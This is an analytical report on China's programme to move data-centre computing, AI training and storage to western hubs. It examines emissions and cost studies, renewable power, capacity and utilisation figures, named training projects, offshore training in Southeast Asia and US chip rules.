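Emissions depend mostly on the grids at each end. Sichuan has abundant hydropower, while Inner Mongolia burns a lot of coal. Guizhou's grid is about as dirty as Guangzhou's, so the benefit there comes from lower losses and better cooling. Zhang, Li and Wang calculate that the Inner Mongolia route would start to cut emissions once the difference in emissions between its grid and Beijing's fell from 255 g to 85 g per kWh.

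The baseline assumes that eastern data centres run on power sent from the west, but the emissions calculation uses the average emission rate of the eastern grid. If Beijing's data centres run on coal power from Inner Mongolia, moving them there would mean burning less of the same coal. Using the Inner Mongolian rate for both locations turns the increase of 1.16 million tonnes into a cut of about 0.64 million. Similarly, if Shanghai's data centres already run on Sichuan's hydropower, nearly all of the carbon benefit of moving them to Sichuan disappears. The energy savings are therefore more reliable than the carbon results.

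No route pays for itself in the study by Zhang, Li and Wang. They count the cost of a duplicate data centre in the west, at $1.56 per watt of capacity a year, and neither the energy savings nor subsidised electricity covers it. Wang Zhaoyang's prices lead to the same conclusion. The typical data centre in the study uses 11.4 kWh per watt a year, so a price gap of 0.25 to 0.58 yuan per kWh saves only $0.42 to $0.97. Zhang, Li and Wang make an important exception, "unless new data centers need to be built anyway". A company that needs a new training cluster has to pay for a building somewhere, so only the difference in cost between the two sites counts. The study is therefore good evidence against emptying a working eastern data centre to fill a western one, but much weaker evidence about where to put a new cluster.

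Zhang, Duan and colleagues are more optimistic. In their 2024 perspective, published in *Engineering* in 2025, they estimate that the programme could cut data-centre emissions by 16% to 20% by 2030 compared with business as usual, and save about $53 billion in electricity costs between 2022 and 2030. They assume that the programme meets its goals and that data is spread evenly across the western hubs. They discuss the heavy investment and long payback periods separately, and do not subtract the investment from the $53 billion.

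Much of the saving in Zhang, Duan and colleagues' scenarios also comes from better buildings. They expect the programme to save 361 million tonnes by 2030, but 278 million less if PUE stayed at 1.49. Relocation alone would then account for less than a quarter of the total, and new eastern data centres can lower their PUE too. The absolute amounts may also be too high, because the scenarios start from 237 billion kWh of data-centre electricity in 2021, more than Zhao and colleagues give for 2025. Such disagreement is normal in this field. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* found estimates of the sector's share of national electricity use from 0.9% to 2.7%.

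The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The *Engineering* paper looks mainly at where future data centres will go, since eastern operators rarely close existing ones, and it leaves construction out of the savings. The *Applied Energy* paper counts a second building against the savings from moving. The *Engineering* approach is closer to the real choice for new training clusters, but its headline figures assume a level of success that nobody had yet observed.

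### Wind, sun and machines that never stop

Training clusters run through the night, when solar farms produce no power. The new project at Zhongwei will have 2 GW of solar panels and wind turbines, and 谷 (2026), in *“瓦特”这样变“比特”*, gives its expected output as 4.14 billion kWh a year. That averages about 470 MW, less than a quarter of its capacity. A 1 GW cluster at full load would need more than 4 GW of the same mix to cover its annual use. It would still need batteries or grid power on windless nights.

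In principle, offline training could follow wind and solar output, because no user is waiting for the result. Yang Bao, interviewed by China Securities Journal (2026), said that operators could schedule it this way, but that most clusters still run as a fixed load. The rules that would let operators earn money from flexibility are immature. Chip prices are another obstacle. In Zakaria's example, each hour of pausing saves at most about $13,000 in electricity but wastes $158,000 worth of machine time. Pausing makes more sense for old chips or for clusters that are short of customers.

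The trials so far are small. In December 2025, State Grid's Shanghai branch and China Telecom took three minutes to move inference jobs running on 104 AI processors from Shanghai to Fujian, which is also on the east coast. This cut demand on Shanghai's grid by 50 kW. In May 2026, Guangdong brought three telecom data centres into its electricity market so that they could do more non-urgent work when prices fell and less when prices rose. Zhao and colleagues describe both trials.

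National policy now calls for planning computing and power together, under the name 算电协同. The term entered the government's annual work report in March 2026. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission and three other agencies issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), which aims for a secure, green and economical energy supply for AI by 2027. GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026) reports that the agencies want to plan large renewable bases and computing hubs together, and to gather computing facilities in places rich in renewable energy. This favours the west but does not require any particular company to train there.

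Datang International, a power company, opened the 500 MW solar plant at Zhongwei on 2 May, and its shares more than doubled within a month. But the company had to issue eight warnings, and told investors that it had no joint computing and power project in operation.

A harder problem is how to share the costs and gains of a joint project. China Securities Journal found that computing companies, power producers and grid operators have no standard way to do this, and that many companies want to take part but are afraid to invest much. *Strategic upgrade and institutional breakthrough of computing-power synergy* (Yang, Zhao and Liu of CAICT, 2026) describes mismatches in location, timing and institutions. Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology expects the experimental phase to last another three years.

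## How much training and storage has moved west

Capacity, utilisation and use for training need separate figures, because a western data centre can be half empty or busy with work other than training. Officials often publish capacity figures and occasionally publish utilisation figures. Nobody appears to publish figures for how much the western hubs are used for training, so the evidence on training comes from named projects.

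### The national totals

China's AI computing capacity is growing so fast that any figure for it needs a date. It was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 (CAICT, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, 2025), 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 (Xinhua, *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, 2026) and 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026 (周 and 赵, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026).

Most of this is in the eight hubs. They held 87.3% of it at the end of 2025, according to a figure that TMTPost's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* (2026) attributes to CAICT. The article is labelled as AI-generated, but the figure is close to one from the National Data Administration. In August 2026, an official there said the hubs and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity together held more than 85%, according to DoNews' *我国智算总规模达245万PFLOPS，超八成集中于国家枢纽* (2026), which is also a machine-written summary.

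Neither percentage measures a move west, because three of the eight hubs are in the east. The percentages also depend on where the counters draw each hub's boundary. CAICT put the hubs' total capacity at 215.5 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was for AI. That AI capacity is only 22% of the national figure for June. To hold 87.3% of the national total by December, the hubs would have had to grow eightfold in nine months while capacity everywhere else shrank by two-thirds.

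The likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different areas. The early one probably covers only the designated clusters, and the later one the whole regions around them. CAICT lists 33 EFLOPS in Beijing, 100 in Shanghai and 62 in Shenzhen (some of it unfinished). Together, these exceed the 174 EFLOPS it gives for all eight hubs. If the 87.3% includes those cities, a new cluster in Shanghai would raise it as much as one of the same size in Gansu.

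CAICT's provincial ranking for 2025 is more direct evidence of the east's lead. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu rank highest, followed by Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Irene and Nick rely largely on this ranking to argue that the westward shift is illusory. They think most new capacity goes to the cheaper outskirts of rich eastern cities, and that the few western sites handle inference for a thinly populated region.

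A reader replied on ChinaTalk that "west" in Chinese economic policy often means less-developed regions, not the geographic west. This definition fits some of the clusters, such as Zhangjiakou in Hebei and Shaoguan in northern Guangdong, which are poorer places near rich ones. Moving work there relieves Beijing and Guangzhou. But the definition also makes the programme easier to call a success, since almost any site outside a big city would count. It doesn't help the training proposal, which concerns the western hubs.

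### What the western hubs have built

The western hubs have grown a great deal since the 2025 ranking.

| Hub | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 315 EFLOPS | Mid-2026 |
| Gansu (Qingyang) | 306 EFLOPS | October 2026 |
| Guizhou | 179 EFLOPS | October 2026 |
| Ningxia (Zhongwei) | More than 230,000 racks | October 2026 |

The first three add up to 800 EFLOPS, about 31% of the national total for September. This estimate is rough because the dates differ, the Inner Mongolia figure comes from TMTPost, and the local totals include a little ordinary computing. The sum would be higher if Ningxia reported capacity instead of racks.

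The local figures may also not be comparable with each other. Qingyang, in Gansu, reported 114 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, while the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 65.5 EFLOPS of AI capacity for all of Jiangsu on the same date. Yet CAICT ranks Jiangsu third and does not place Gansu in the top ten. Either the ranking uses data from earlier in 2025, or Qingyang counts more generously than CAICT does. Without Qingyang, the western share falls to 19%. That is still a lot of computing for provinces with few large cities, so "illusory" is too strong.

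向 reports that more than 90% of Guizhou's computing users come from outside the province. This is evidence against the idea that western centres serve the local population, but the figure doesn't measure how much work those users send, and some of them may be in neighbouring Chongqing or Sichuan. The province also subsidised some of this use with computing vouchers, which 天眼新闻 puts at more than 138 million yuan for about 270 organisations, over 90% of them from outside Guizhou.

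Qingyang's computing capacity rose 168% in under ten months and reached the 2026 target two months early, according to 颉 (2026), in *甘肃庆阳算力规模突破30万P*. The number of racks barely changed, from 102,000 early in the year (经济日报, *“东数西算”是怎么算的*, 2026) to just over 110,000 in October (向). Average capacity per rack therefore rose from 1.1 P to 2.8 P, and rack counts, the usual measure in 2022, are now a very poor measure of AI computing.

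The cluster was meant for non-real-time work, but it also handles about 12 trillion tokens a day, which 颉 puts at nearly 10% of the national total. The state broadcaster says the cluster handles more than a quarter of the tokens of "independent" large models (CCTV, *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长*, 2026). "Independent" presumably excludes models from the big internet companies, which would explain the higher share.

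If a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, 12 trillion tokens a day need about 11 EFLOPS running constantly. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in inference. At 10% of that speed, the work would occupy 110 EFLOPS, or 36% of the Qingyang cluster, and at 30% it would occupy 12%. Either way, plenty of capacity would be left for training, but that doesn't show that anyone is training there.

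Much of the data-centre capacity announced in Inner Mongolia doesn't exist yet. By June 2026 Ulanqab had signed 89 projects, and TMTPost puts the city's operating and planned capacity at 12.5 GW, more than ten times what was running in 2025. DeepSeek's planned site there would add about 1 GW, and the company hopes to have part of it working by the end of 2027 or early 2028. An industry insider told 科创板日报 that DeepSeek already rents data centres in the city. At Horinger, near Hohhot, 26 computing centres are under construction, according to CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026).

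CCTV reports that builders in Zhongwei are working through the winter because orders rose sharply in 2026. According to 向, the city mainly serves the Beijing region and has one of China's first bases with 10,000 AI chips. Still, its 230,000 racks are less than a third of the 720,000 that all of Ningxia was supposed to have by 2025.

### Full clusters and empty racks

Reports differ on how busy western data centres are. 天眼新闻, a Guizhou outlet, says that customers use more than 96% of the province's computing capacity. In Qingyang, the company Yisuan told 经济日报 that its 10,000-chip cluster had run at nearly 80% utilisation since opening in 2024. That cluster has 2,500 P of computing capacity, about 2% of Qingyang's total at the time.

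Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, described the other extreme, an AI computing centre in a western city, in an article that Irene and Nick summarise. The city built the centre more than 20 km out of town for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Operators had filled fewer than half the racks, and the installed servers ran at less than 30% of capacity. If the racks are alike, less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

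The newspaper presented this case as part of a wider pattern. China had nearly 150 such centres in operation by late 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction, some of them "divorced from actual needs". In February 2025, China Economic Weekly found the same rush to build in Ningxia, Xinjiang, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. CAICT wrote later that year that use varied widely between AI computing centres and was a particular problem where local governments or state investment companies had led construction.

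Part of the gap comes from different meanings of "utilisation". CAICT found that a training cluster does well if it performs 40% to 50% of the operations its chips could perform in theory, because chips spend so much time waiting for data and for each other. Guizhou's 96% therefore can't be a share of operations. It is probably the share of machines that are rented or running a job, and a centre can have every machine rented while performing less than half of its theoretical operations.

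Age and design explain more of the idle capacity. Ji Xinhua of UCloud told 科创板日报 that some low-power data centres stand idle, while high-power ones get orders before building starts. The AI racks in Alibaba's newer centres each draw about 100 kW, while TMTPost puts a traditional server rack at about 10 kW. A half-empty building from 2022 may lack the power supply and cooling for the machines that customers now want, so the west can be short of high-power capacity even while older data centres have space to spare.

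The newer kind is certainly in short supply. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the company had never had quite enough computing. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, less than planned, mainly because it couldn't buy enough chips. The shortage is good news for a western centre that has chips, but not for one with only racks, because the companies that might fill them can't get the hardware either.

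Besides the reluctance of eastern companies to accept longer delays, Communications Weekly raised two obstacles in March 2026. Some western hubs still had mostly general-purpose computing, and skilled operators were scarce. The complaint about general-purpose computing can't apply to Guizhou or Qingyang, where AI chips provide 98% and 99% of capacity. The complaint about staffing is more persuasive. A 2021 survey that Irene and Nick cite found that 87.5% of data-centre staff were in north, east and south China, and a training run that loses hours to each fault needs good engineers on site. Officials in the west accept that utilisation is a problem. *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (郑 and 牟, 2026), an otherwise glowing account of Hohhot, lists it among the things the city still has to improve.

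### Which models train in the west

Wang Zhaoyang of Alibaba Cloud made the boldest claim about training, telling 科创板日报 that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips had "basically" moved west of the Hu Huanyong Line, a diagonal from Heihe in the north-east to Tengchong in the south-west. The great majority of China's population lives east of the line.

China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, but Xinhua's account of the official count does not give their locations. The clusters that CAICT and the newspapers name are on both sides of the line. Hohhot and Zhongwei fit Wang's description, but Harbin and Shanghai do not. China Mobile's 6.93 EFLOPS cluster in Harbin was the largest run by any telecoms operator in the world, according to CAICT, and China Telecom has a pool of 10,000 domestic chips in Shanghai that can train models with a trillion parameters. Guizhou is also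 east of the line, although it is one of the four western hubs and has what 天眼新闻 calls the country's largest single AI cluster built with Chinese technology.

Wang's claim was wrong, or at least overstated, about the clusters that already existed. It fits what companies are building now better. Yisuan, Tencent Cloud and the chip maker Enflame have begun work on a 100,000-chip cluster in Qingyang, and DeepSeek's 1 GW site will be in Ulanqab.

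Few training projects have been named. Momenta, a self-driving company, trains its driving models in Qingyang, 颉 reports. CCTV expects a new centre there, with more than 12,000 racks for training and inference, to cut the wait for an upgraded driving model from months to hours. It is less clear whether other customers train models there. Yisuan lists training among its services, but its best-known customer, the photo app Meitu, uses Qingyang to generate images, which is inference.

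A single large training run also needs only a small share of the west's computing capacity. CAICT cites Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days. At roughly 1 PFLOPS a chip, that is 16 EFLOPS, or 5% of Qingyang's rated capacity. A handful of well-known models could train there and leave most of the machines free.

CAICT estimates that 90% of training jobs adapt existing models of modest size, and that a local centre with about 100 P can handle them. Cities such as Nanjing and Hangzhou already run centres for this work. But pre-training takes 90% to 99% of the computing used to train a large model. The west could therefore attract much of the computing used for training while most training jobs stayed in local centres.

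#### Chongqing and Xinjiang

The clearest official attempt to send training west is "Xinjiang computing into Chongqing" (疆算入渝). Chongqing, itself a western city, sends data 2,000 km to Xinjiang, where computers powered by wind and solar train models on it. The results go back to Chongqing's industry, according to CCTV. This fully matches the arrangement of training models in one place and using them in another, although Xinjiang is not one of the eight hubs.

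The General Office of the Chongqing Municipal Government plans clusters of more than 10,000 chips at a Chongqing base in Xinjiang, with two separate fibre routes linking the base to Chongqing in case one fails. The city wants to increase the AI capacity it can dispatch from 30,000 P in 2025 to 50,000 P in 2026 and 100,000 P in 2027. These totals include machines in Chongqing, and the plan doesn't give Xinjiang's share. The city also calls the Xinjiang clusters "token factories", so they may do a good deal of inference.

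Eastern cities have tried something similar on a smaller scale. Shanghai runs a platform for renting out idle computing, which offered 18,000 P by July 2025, including some in Karamay, Xinjiang. More results are available for a platform in nearby Wuxi. CAICT reports that it had 3,555 P, including 524 P outside the city, and had served 17 companies for 24 million yuan in total. Even if all the outside capacity was in the west, which is unlikely, it would be 15% of the capacity in a small market.

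Cheaper private network lines between regions may help. Fang Lei of the computing company Jiuzhang told China Securities Journal that a line that once cost more than a million yuan a year now rents for 200,000 to 300,000, which has made it commercially practical to combine computing from several regions. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) still lists network bottlenecks and the mismatch of supply and demand as limits on the industry.

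### Training in Southeast Asia

China's biggest developers may be turning to Malaysia rather than Inner Mongolia. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres in late 2025, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times ran as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Two people with direct knowledge said the practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. The companies typically leased space from non-Chinese owners, which was legal.

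This is a problem for the western hubs because these companies were willing to train far from home, as the proposal assumes, but went where the best chips were. Cheap electricity in Ulanqab could not make up for slower hardware. Alibaba was also sending some of its training abroad, which complicates Wang's account of training moving west.

DeepSeek kept its training in China, using Nvidia chips it had bought before the export bans, and was working with Huawei on Chinese ones. Developers that customise models with a Chinese client's private data also have to do so in China, because companies may not take that data out of the country. Customised training is therefore a more dependable market for the western hubs than training flagship models, though a client in Shanghai can just as well choose a data centre in Shanghai.

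American policy may send some training back to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the centres are. The rule is too recent to have visibly changed where anyone trains. If it stays in force, developers who return will probably have to use more Chinese chips, which strengthens the case for cheap power in western China.

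The rule also helps clarify Guizhou's reported role in training Kimi, a model made by Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot's major releases would slow to one a year or fewer if it lost all overseas access to Nvidia chips. Some of the work on Kimi may well have been done in Guizhou, but Moonshot evidently depends on machines elsewhere for much of its training.

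### Storage

Data storage in western China has a longer history than training there, but the statistics on it are much poorer. No agency or company appears to have published how much eastern data the western hubs hold, let alone how much of it is archives and backups.

The best evidence of uptake is the list of national projects that have signed up for Guizhou. Besides the backup centres of the market regulator and the water ministry, 天眼新闻 names a clearing data centre for the People's Bank of China and a data centre for the Ministry of Public Security. Central government bodies clearly trust the province with important data. But they answer to the same leadership that wants the hubs filled, so their choice is weak evidence of what a private company in Hangzhou would do. The clearing centre also presumably handles live payments data, not cold data.

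The only volume figure available is the capacity of one storage platform. CAICT reports that the main centre of the Guizhou hub has built a 50 PB platform for unstructured data such as documents, images and video, and describes it as moving eastern storage to Guizhou. CAICT doesn't say how full the platform is or who owns the contents. The platform's capacity is about 0.003% of the national storage target for 2025. Guizhou must hold far more data in total, since Apple, Huawei and Tencent all have large data centres there, but much of that data is probably in daily use.

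Guizhou has shifted some of its focus from storage to computing. According to 天眼新闻, the province soon realised that storing data alone has limited value. CAICT describes the same change in Gui'an, from a "storage centre" to one that puts AI computing first.

More training in the west does not necessarily mean more storage there. He Baohong argued in 2022 that eastern data sent west for processing would have to be stored there. CAICT now describes a set-up in which a fast line connects computing and storage clusters in different places, so that sensitive training samples can stay where their owner wants them. A company in Shanghai could then rent chips in Gansu and keep its data in Shanghai.
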